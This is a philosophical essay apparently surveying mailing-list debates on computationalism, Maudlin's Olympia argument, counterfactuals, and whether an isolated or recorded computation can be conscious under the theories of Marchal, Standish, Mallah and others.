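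Kory Heath, replying to Marchal, proposed a version without lasers. A computer runs the Game of Life on a grid that contains conscious creatures and stores what every cell does. It then plays the history back by copying the stored states into the grid, which Heath compared to flipping through a picture book. In another run, the computer calculates half the cells from the rules and copies the rest. Heath asked what happens to a creature if half its brain is calculated and half copied. His version also addresses a suggestion by Telmo Menezes, another contributor, that Alice's dream might depend on the state of the entire universe, which no film could capture. In the Game of Life, the computer can store the creature's entire universe.

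Stathis Papaioannou asked what would be wrong with saying the copied creatures are conscious too. Resch thought they aren't, because one can interpret stored bits in infinitely many ways, while the rules of a running program give the bits a definite meaning. Papaioannou's suggestion would block both Maudlin's argument and Marchal's, since both assume that replaying a recording is too trivial to produce an experience.

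Marchal agrees with Resch that a recording is not a computation. The recording is correct only for one run and would go wrong if anything changed. Marchal credits Maudlin with showing that inactive devices can restore the correct responses, so any experience could occur with arbitrarily little physical activity. Like Maudlin, he considers this absurd, but he keeps computationalism and rejects supervenience. In his view, a pain that someone feels at a certain place and time belongs to "a type or a sheaf of computations", which exist in arithmetic whether or not any machine runs them. His reason is that only types of computation determine what would have happened in all the other cases.

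This conclusion goes further than the argument supports. If Olympia's toothache doesn't depend only on her moving parts, it could depend on the moving and motionless parts together. The spare Klaras are physical objects, and a computationalist can say that Olympia needs them to be conscious. To rule this out, Marchal would have to assume that parts can't matter while inactive, an assumption that the supervenience claim implies and that he rejects.

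### When the idle parts are not idle

Standish's reply to Maudlin works if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. If Olympia's program has a fixed input, the same program receives other inputs in other branches. If it has no input, errors and noise will still change its states in some branches. In those branches the floats move and the spare Klaras start to work, so jamming their gears makes a physical difference somewhere in the multiverse. Standish therefore rejects the assumption that the spare Klaras do nothing, and he can accept Maudlin's three claims if supervenience applies to the whole multiverse.

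He doesn't think this makes matter fundamental. In his view, a multiverse contains every possible human experience, so it is large enough for the first seven steps of Marchal's argument, which already make the underlying hardware irrelevant to what people observe. In a comment on his blog post *Movie Graph Argument Revisted*, he adds that the many-worlds interpretation allows all possible computations to occur, each in its own universe. The conflict between computationalism and supervenience remains only if there is a single universe too small to run a dovetailer.

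A universe that contains every experience creates another problem, which Standish describes in the case of the dovetailer. Alice's consciousness can supervene on her classroom, because her experience can't change without a change in the room. But the room also contains Bob's experience, so we can switch from discussing Alice's experience to Bob's without any change in the room. Since a dovetailer contains all experiences, Standish concludes that consciousness as such can't supervene on it. The same seems to be true of his multiverse. At most, Alice's experience supervenes on part of it, and he would have to explain why that part includes branches in which Olympia breaks down.

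Finney doubted that those branches could matter. Olympia's operator sets her up so carefully that the spare Klaras start only where something breaks or the operator makes a mistake. Such branches have a tiny weight and no effect on the branch where everything goes as planned. They also don't clearly distinguish the two versions of Olympia. Somewhere in the multiverse the pieces of metal fail to jam the gears and the spare Klaras work, so the blocked Olympia should have a toothache too. If only the nearest branches count, the floats never move in either version. Finney thought Standish's idea was more plausible for a machine that someone deliberately puts into a quantum superposition of the planned run and the runs that start the spare Klaras, but Maudlin's operator doesn't use Olympia this way.

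Standish could answer the point about blocked machines by comparing how often a spare Klara takes over in the branches where a float moves. She does so in nearly all of them if her gears are free of metal, but in very few if metal is in them. This distinguishes the two versions, but it doesn't explain why the rare branches where a float moves should determine whether Olympia has a toothache in all the others.

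### Programs without input

Standish also suggests an alternative that doesn't require other branches to exist, in which a computation can be conscious only if it receives input from a physical environment that is not itself computational. He thinks that even beings inside a dovetailer observe such an environment, because first-person indeterminacy makes their observations random. Input-free programs like Maudlin's would then never be conscious. This rejects the sufficiency claim, since Maudlin assumes that a program and its starting memory can be enough for consciousness.

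People are conscious in dreams while receiving very little from outside, but Standish argues that this doesn't show that input-free programs can be conscious. In Standish's view, a dream is not an input-free program, because the dreaming brain processes random data that it generates itself, such as noise in the synapses, which the brain's chaotic dynamics can amplify.

This is a good answer for people and animals, but it is hard to see why the noise should matter so much. Suppose a computer simulates Ann's sleeping brain and takes the noise from a Geiger counter. Someone saves the readings and writes them into the program before a second run. By Standish's rule, Ann is conscious only in the first run, even though her simulated brain goes through the same states in both and she could not tell from her dream where the numbers came from.

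The rule also depends on where the program ends and its environment begins. If one computer simulates Ann's mind and another simulates her room, her program receives input from outside. If a single computer simulates both, her mind gets the same sights and sounds, but the program as a whole receives no input. Standish can say that neither arrangement is enough, because a simulated room is computational. The randomness would then have to come from other programs that share Ann's present state and later diverge. Her consciousness would therefore depend on more than the program that is running, but the patient who said "yes, doctor" was supposed to need only that program.

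### Deleting what never runs

In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Mark Bishop argues that what a machine would have done with different input can't affect what it experiences. He begins with Turing's example of a wheel that clicks round through three positions unless a brake stops it. If the brake stays off, the wheel can follow only one path, such as 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A robot's program may have a vast number of branches, but it too follows a single path once its input is fixed.

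Bishop then imagines two robots, each with a red square in front of its camera. R1 runs a program that reproduces the detailed organisation of a conscious brain. R2 only steps through the same series of states, like the clock whose readings stood for Ann's states. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on counterfactuals will say only R1 sees red, because only R1 would have responded correctly to a different input.

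Suppose an engineer goes through R1's program and, at each branch the program reaches, deletes the path it doesn't take. R1 keeps reporting a red square, and after enough deletions it works just like R2. If R2 has no experience, R1's experience of red must have changed at some point, although the engineer deleted only instructions that never ran. Bishop finds this implausible and concludes that both robots have the same experience. But by Putnam's method of labelling, a rock can go through R2's states. Bishop therefore rejects the claim that running a program is enough for consciousness, because it would make rocks conscious too.

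In the talk *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (2006), Ron Chrisley presents Bishop's argument as a dilemma. If computation requires little or no causal structure, it depends too much on the observer to explain consciousness. A stronger causal requirement avoids this problem, but then the computationalist has to explain why R1's deleted paths mattered.

Chalmers objected that R2 is insensitive to its input and acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop replies that damage can make R1 insensitive as well. If the link from R1's camera breaks and its memory always contains an image of a red square, R1 will report red whatever is in front of it. Bishop thinks this wouldn't remove R1's experience.

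Chalmers answers that the robot with the broken camera is like a blind person. Its internal processes would still have gone differently if its internal states had been different. R2 is more like a humanoid programmed to go through one particular series of brain states, and Chalmers finds it plausible that the blind person is conscious and the humanoid isn't. He also thinks his argument about replacing neurons with chips doesn't help Bishop, because it relies on the person keeping the same beliefs throughout. The deletions would probably destroy R1's beliefs, so by the end there may be nobody who wrongly believes that they see red.

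Chalmers also rejects Bishop's premise that unused paths can't affect experience. He admits it is hard to see how a mere disposition to respond differently could matter to consciousness, but thinks it is just as hard to see how any physical property could. Rejecting the premise would also answer Maudlin, because two systems with the same activity could then have different experiences.

Mallah, who is also a computationalist, rejects all arguments from gradual replacement, including Chalmers's. He imagines gradually removing parts of a brain and giving the remaining parts the signals that the missing ones would have sent. No experience remains once the whole brain is gone, so it must have diminished along the way. The remaining parts couldn't have detected this, because they received the same signals as before. For example, if the visual system were gone but the parts that form beliefs about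 experience remained, the partial brain would wrongly believe it could see. R1 could likewise lose its experience of red while still reporting it. Mallah's argument works against Bishop, but it also deprives computationalists of a popular reason to think a silicon brain would be conscious.

If unused parts do matter, Olympia's toothache could fade gradually rather than stop suddenly. A piece of metal blocking one spare Klara changes only how Olympia would respond to memories that first differ from the expected one at that Klara's step. If someone blocked the Klaras one at a time, the toothache might weaken a little with each. But Olympia would still fill and drain the same troughs, so if she were describing her toothache in writing, her words would stay the same.

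## Whether a computation run alone can be conscious

Maudlin's spare Klaras do nothing, but they are at least part of the machine that has the toothache. Some theories of weight tie Ann's conscious state to programs that have no physical connection with her computer. One could therefore argue that without those programs she would not be conscious:

1. A conscious state gets its weight from the computations that pass through it.
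2. A single finite computation contributes nothing to this weight.
3. Therefore, if only one finite computation passes through a state, the state has no weight.
4. A state with no weight is not conscious.
5. Therefore, an isolated computation is not conscious.

The first two steps come from Marchal. Kelly (2009) started a discussion on the Everything List, *Consciousness is information?*, in which Marchal wrote that he could associate his consciousness "only to the infinity of computations" that go through his state. Five years earlier, he had remarked that one can argue that "finite computations are of measure null". He didn't take step 5, which conflicts with his own "yes, doctor" assumption. Under that assumption, the patient gets one artificial brain without anyone first checking whether other computers are running the same program.

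Stathis Papaioannou stated the principle behind the operation in the list discussion *How can we know if a robot is conscious?*. We can't know whether a particular being is conscious, he wrote, but we can know that if it is, anything functionally equivalent to it is too. Standish similarly argues that if consciousness doesn't depend on the computation, a copy of a conscious program might not be conscious, and the patient would have no reason to trust the doctor.

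### Three ways to be alone

A run is isolated if no other run anywhere passes through the same states. It is not isolated merely because someone considers it apart from infinitely many others. People also call a program "alone" when it runs on a sealed machine, which receives nothing from its surroundings. This is a separate property, since thousands of sealed machines could be running the same program, and a robot with a unique program could be walking around a city.

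Marchal's remark about finite computations concerns one run among infinitely many, because the dovetailer runs all the others too. The conclusion in step 5 is about an isolated run, so the objection switches between two different cases. Eastmond is closer to the conclusion, since he denies in *The Doomsday Argument, Consciousness and Many Worlds* that any single deterministic program can produce consciousness. Standish's suggestion that input-free programs are never conscious applies to sealed machines.

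Brent Meeker, another contributor to the list, also had doubts about sealed machines. In Kelly's discussion, Jesse Mazer asked him about a robot that points at a cat when asked what a cat is. Meeker agreed that the robot was conscious. Mazer then imagined the same program controlling a simulated body that points at a simulated cat. Meeker answered that the simulated robot is conscious relative to its simulated world, but that this world gets its meaning from us. Under a different mapping, the same program might be a simulation of their email exchange.

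But if everyone who knows how to interpret the simulation died while the program was running, the program would still go through the same states, and it is hard to see why the robot's experience would change. We may need the programmers to tell us that the robot is talking about cats, but that doesn't mean the robot needs them to experience anything. In any case, Meeker's doubt has nothing to do with weight, because making more copies of the sealed machine wouldn't resolve it.

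### How a history can weigh nothing

Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin every second forever, and each endless sequence of results is one history. Her state after heads, tails, heads has a weight of 1/8, even though each history that passes through it has a weight of zero. If a weight of zero ruled out experience, none of these histories would contain any experience, even though together they have a weight of 1, just as points with no length make up a line.

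Marchal's "finite computations" have no weight for a slightly different reason. He wants to weight complete histories, which go on forever if nothing stops them. A program that simulates Ann and stops tonight isn't one of these, so it gets no weight. This exclusion follows from Marchal's choice of what to weight, and is no reason to think that the program simulates nobody this afternoon.

Step 2 does not hold under the other theories. If Ann's program is 100 bits long, it contributes 2<sup>−100</sup> to her weight under Standish's formula, which is tiny but positive. UDASSA also gives a positive weight to every program that outputs her state. Mallah gives each independent implementation the same weight, and one working computer counts as one implementation.

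Step 4 is true if weight is the amount of experience. But on that reading, a single reliable computer running Ann's mind has a weight of one, so step 2 is false. If weight is a chance, a run can have a weight of zero, but then step 4 is false.

The two readings are easy to confuse in an infinite universe. Suppose that every star has a planet with one computer running Bob's mind, and that only one planet in the universe has a computer running Ann's. Mallah suggests that if there are infinitely many implementations, one might compare their densities instead of counting them. Bob's density is one per star, while Ann's falls from one per thousand stars to one per million as the region counted grows, and approaches zero. A randomly chosen experience will almost certainly be Bob's, but Ann still exists and has as much experience as she would if hers were the only mind in the universe.

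### Padding the program

It may not be possible to isolate a computation. If we add an instruction to the program that simulates Ann, either one that it never reaches or one that prints a full stop after she has gone to bed, we get a different program that takes her through the same conscious states. We can keep adding instructions like these, so infinitely many programs contain the same day of Ann's life. If all programs count, including those that nobody runs, no conscious state belongs to only one of them.

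These extra programs needn't make her weight infinite. Suppose that a machine ignores any number of 1s at the start of its input, together with the first 0 that follows, and runs the rest. If the rest is a 20-bit program for Ann, its padded versions have 21 bits, 22 bits, 23 bits and so on. Their total weight is

2<sup>−21</sup> + 2<sup>−22</sup> + 2<sup>−23</sup> + … = 2<sup>−20</sup>,

which is what a single 20-bit program would contribute.

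At least some of the padded programs carry out different computations from the original, since the program that prints a full stop at bedtime does something the original doesn't. One could reply that an unused instruction doesn't create a second computation. By Standish's test, that is true of instructions a program could never reach, because programs that differ only in those belong to the same class.

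Padding of this kind doesn't help if each finite computation contributes exactly zero, as in step 2, because the padded programs can be listed, and even an infinite list of zeros sums to zero. Marchal needs a collection too large to list, which he can get by having Ann's program read an endless string of bits that has no effect on her. The histories for all the possible strings can have positive weight together even if each one has none. In Kelly's discussion, Marchal includes histories with this sort of "noisy background" among those that a person has to take into account. This explains how Ann's state could have some weight, but not how much.

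### A universe with one computer

The padding argument works only if programs count even when nobody runs them. Imagining instructions that could have been added to Ann's program doesn't create a second physical run of it. If only physical runs count, a small universe could contain a single computer that runs Ann's program just once.

In Standish's universe that is too small for a dovetailer, Ann's run could be isolated. Computationalism implies that she would then be conscious. The weights that Marchal derives from the dovetailer couldn't be used to show otherwise, because no dovetailer would be running.

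Standish thinks that believing in such a universe requires accepting ultrafinitism, the view that there is a largest number, because some number would be the largest ever computed. This doesn't follow. Numbers could continue beyond the largest one that a machine reaches, just as a novel could be longer than the longest one anyone ever writes. Someone can therefore believe that all the padded programs exist as mathematical objects but deny that they produce any experience.

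Peter Jones, who also wrote to the list, seems to have held a view like this. In *Maudlin's Computation and Consciousness*, a later list discussion, Marchal recalls Jones's objection that a computation can be conscious only if it is supported by primary matter, meaning matter that doesn't derive from anything more basic. Marchal calls this view magical thinking and compares it to that of creationists who accept the evidence for evolution but insist that God was needed to make evolution possible.

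Comparing matter to the creationist's God is unfair to someone who believes in a small universe. Matter in a small universe affects which programs run, and therefore which experiences occur, whereas the creationist's God doesn't affect which species evolve. Standish accepts that matter makes this difference. Marchal needs his argument about the filmed brain to show that matter is superfluous even in a small universe, and a computationalist can resist that argument by holding that the motionless parts of a machine are relevant too.

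Jones and Marchal also disagreed about which view is simpler, in a discussion that *Against Mechanism* (Allen, 2010) started. Jones argued that a world plus our experience of it is simpler than the same world and experience plus a vat or computer that generates the experience. Rex Allen replied that such scenarios only arrange the causes of experience differently, and Jones answered that the vat is an extra thing. Marchal claimed that elementary arithmetic is conceptually simpler than any other theory so far. Jones counts the things that exist according to a theory, while Marchal looks at how little he has to assume to generate everything else. If Marchal's theory is simpler in his sense, that would only be a reason to doubt that we live in a universe with one computer, and wouldn't show that Ann would be unconscious in such a universe.

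### An endless life on one computer

Eastmond's argument that a single program can't be conscious doesn't depend on finite computations having zero weight. He imagines a conscious life of N moments, each equally likely to be the present one. Finding out which moment is present takes log<sub>2</sub> N bits of information. With eight moments, three yes-or-no questions are enough, since each answer rules out half of the remaining moments.

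If the life never ends, each answer leaves infinitely many moments to choose from, so the questions never end. Eastmond infers that the present moment must carry infinitely many bits. But there are more infinite strings of bits than moments in an endless life, because only the moments can be put in a numbered list. He considers this a contradiction and concludes that an endless conscious life is impossible.

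Eastmond then supposes that a computer program produces a conscious life of finite length. A programmer could add an instruction that clears the memory and restarts the program, over and over. Each life would feel the same, but the computer gives off heat, and the disorder of the computer and its surroundings keeps increasing. He therefore counts the moments of every repetition as new ones. The modified program would produce an endless conscious life, which he has just ruled out, so he concludes that the original program can't be conscious either. He proposes instead that each conscious moment belongs to many quantum histories, each corresponding to a different program.

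Several people criticised the argument after Nyman (2011) brought it to the list in *Interesting paper on consciousness, computation and MWI*. A contributor called Pierz pointed out that people have to work out where they are in their lives, for instance from a calendar, and that a computer that keeps clearing its memory can't do so. Astronomers couldn't calculate the Earth's position in an infinite universe either, but this doesn't show that the universe is finite.

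Standish found a mistake in Eastmond's mathematics. Eastmond labels the moments of an endless life with fractions, but any fraction can be specified with finite information because it can be written as two whole numbers. Standish also thinks that different moments must have different weights. If the chances of being in successive moments are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, finding oneself in the tenth moment provides ten bits of information, and the paradox disappears. Eastmond gets infinitely many bits only by dividing the probability equally over an endless list, which is impossible.

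Eastmond's alternative has a problem too. If a conscious moment needs many deterministic programs at once, a single deterministic program, the dovetailer, can run all of them. Eastmond would have to explain why many histories can produce consciousness together in a quantum universe but not on one computer.

### Switching off a distant computer

Suppose a physical run needed other runs to be conscious. Ann's program is running on a computer on Earth and on one other computer, in a galaxy so distant that no signal can pass between them. Someone there switches that computer off. The run on Earth is now the only one, so Ann's toothache stops, but she keeps complaining about it exactly as before. A doctor who wanted to know whether a patient with an artificial brain would be conscious couldn't find out by examining the brain, the patient or anything else within reach.

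This is even harder to accept than Maudlin's example of the pieces of metal between the gears. The metal at least changes what Olympia would do if something went wrong. Switching off the distant computer changes nothing about the one on Earth, including how it would respond to other inputs.

Mallah discusses a principle he calls locality of measure, which rules out this kind of dependence. Under this principle, an observer's weight can't change because of events too far away for even light to connect them with the observer. The principle applies to weights but not to the chances Mallah calculates from them. A death in the distant galaxy can change the chance that a randomly chosen experience is Ann's, but it can't make her toothache any better or worse.

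Marchal can avoid the problem in another way. In his theory, the other computations that pass through Ann's state are facts of arithmetic, so nobody can make her lose consciousness by switching them off. But then the computer on Earth isn't what makes her conscious, since the same facts would hold if someone smashed it. This makes it less clear what the doctor is offering the patient.

### What the doctor provides

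Tangenes (1999) quotes an email to the list in which Marchal answered this question. Marchal wrote that "running" a machine makes sense only relative to someone. In his view, Ann's consciousness isn't tied to the computer's physical activity, but running her program on a computer here lets her consciousness show itself to us, and we come to share a history with her.

Ten years later, in Kelly's discussion, Marchal gave the example of a doctor who scans a patient's brain, encodes it as a string of bits and puts the string in a fridge. He says this patient will not survive in the history that we probably share. People who say "yes" to the doctor want a brain that works in that history.

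This answer is consistent. One artificial brain is enough for the patient to wake up, recognise their family and go home. The decision also matters to the patient, because after agreeing to the operation they will presumably wake up with an artificial brain in most of the histories that follow. But the patient probably thought the device would produce their experience, whereas in Marchal's theory it only connects their experience with ours.

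In a reply to Marchal's email, Gisle Tangenes followed the philosopher John Searle in arguing that computation is not an intrinsic feature of any physical system. On this view, a machine computes only relative to someone who interprets it, just as a thing is a chair only because people treat it as one. Tangenes concluded that computation can't generate consciousness. Marchal agreed that running a program is relative to an observer, but concluded that consciousness doesn't come from the physical run. If Ma and Kanai are right that some computational properties don't depend on an observer, neither conclusion follows.

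Earlier in 1999, Marchal had rejected the question of whether computations are conscious, in *consciousness based on information or computation?*. Another contributor had suggested that a computation is something that produces an output. Marchal objected that some programs never stop, and also mentioned dreaming brains. He wrote that no string, computation, computer or brain can be conscious, and that "only a person can be conscious". He thought the question should be whether a string or a computation can "incarnate" a person relative to an environment, and that computationalism implies that both can.

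If we take this literally, step 5 is true of every computation and every brain, isolated or not. But one can restate the objection by asking whether an isolated computation can embody a person. Marchal's 1999 wording suggests that it can, since he writes of "a computation" in the singular, and a program could simulate the environment as well as the person.

By 2009, he wrote that he needed infinitely many histories from the first-person perspective. The two statements are compatible if they answer different questions. An engineer can point to one computation that embodies Ann, while Ann can't tell which of the infinitely many computations through her state is hers. But her inability to tell them apart doesn't show that she needs all of them to have an experience.

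### What one run has to contain

Meeker said that he wouldn't refuse the doctor's offer either, because the doctor would replace part of his brain with a mechanism that carries out a process, not just a set of states. His reason doesn't involve other computations. Kelly had proposed that consciousness is the information in each state, so that no process is needed to get from one state to the next. Meeker suspected that this leaves out something essential.

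Papaioannou tested this idea by imagining a machine in two parts. The first part reaches state A and punches the result on a card. An operator loads the card into the second part, which puts that part into state B. Papaioannou then supposed that the operator drops the card into a cabinet containing every possible card. The operator might pick the right one on a hunch, or load all of them in turn to be sure of including it. If the machine is conscious only when the operator knows which card is right, the computation must depend on what the operator is thinking, and it is unclear how it could.

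Meeker replied that a process needs a rule that joins its states, so it is the same process if the operator follows the rule but not if the operator picks the right card by luck. But he thought the machine would still be conscious in the lucky case, which he compared to a Boltzmann brain and considered too improbable to worry about. Papaioannou pointed out that it needn't be improbable, because an operator with two cards in one pocket might have forgotten which was which and would then be right half the time. Meeker answered that a different rule might produce a different consciousness, though a difference in a single moment wouldn't amount to much.

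Meeker's concession about the lucky operator weakens his case for a rule, because the machine is apparently conscious without following one. But whichever of them is right, they are looking for what matters in the machine and in how its states follow one another. An isolated run can have any of the features they discuss.

### What each theory implies

Neither Christiano nor Müller requires a computation to be physically run. In *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, Christiano says he doesn't mean anything physical by the "execution" of a computation. He suspects that the mathematical possibility of his thoughts is enough for conscious experience. Müller's theory assigns a chance to every state that could come next, but McQueen and Müller point out that a patient under anaesthetic is also in some state. Having a next state with a definite chance therefore doesn't imply being conscious now.

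The table applies each theory to a universe whose only computer runs Ann's program once. "Stated" marks what an author wrote, and "inferred" marks what seems to follow from the theory.

| Theory | Weight | Is Ann conscious? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchal | Arguably zero for the finite run, but her state gets weight from endless histories (stated) | Yes, with or without the computer (inferred) | Experience belongs to all the computations through her state, which exist in arithmetic (stated) |
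| Standish | At least 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> if her program has ℓ bits (inferred) | Yes, if the program is the right one (inferred), but not if it needs outside input and has none (stated as an alternative) | In a universe too small for a dovetailer, conscious beings exist only where the right program physically runs (stated) |
| UDASSA | More than zero, for example 2<sup>−1,300</sup> (inferred) | Probably, with or without the computer (inferred) | Christiano suspects that the mathematical possibility of her thoughts is enough (stated) |
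| Mallah | 1 (inferred) | Yes, if her program is of a conscious kind (inferred) | Every independent implementation counts equally (stated), and neuroscience and AI research must find out which kinds are conscious (stated) |
| Algorithmic idealism | None for her present state, only chances for the next one (stated) | The theory doesn't determine this (inferred) | Being in a state doesn't imply being conscious (stated) |

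None of these theories implies that Ann is unconscious because her run is the only one. They disagree more sharply about what happens if someone switches the computer off. Under Mallah's count, her weight falls from 1 to 0 and her experience ends. It also ends in the small universe that Standish describes. In Marchal's theory, her state still has endless continuations in arithmetic, but she can no longer share a history with anyone near the computer.

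Under UDASSA, Ann's next state still has some weight after the computer stops, because a program could simulate the universe up to that moment, copy Ann's program from the computer's memory and continue running it. If the additional instructions take 50 bits, her next state has a weight of about 2<sup>−1,350</sup> instead of 2<sup>−1,300</sup>. That is about a million billion times smaller, but if Christiano's suspicion is correct, she is still conscious.
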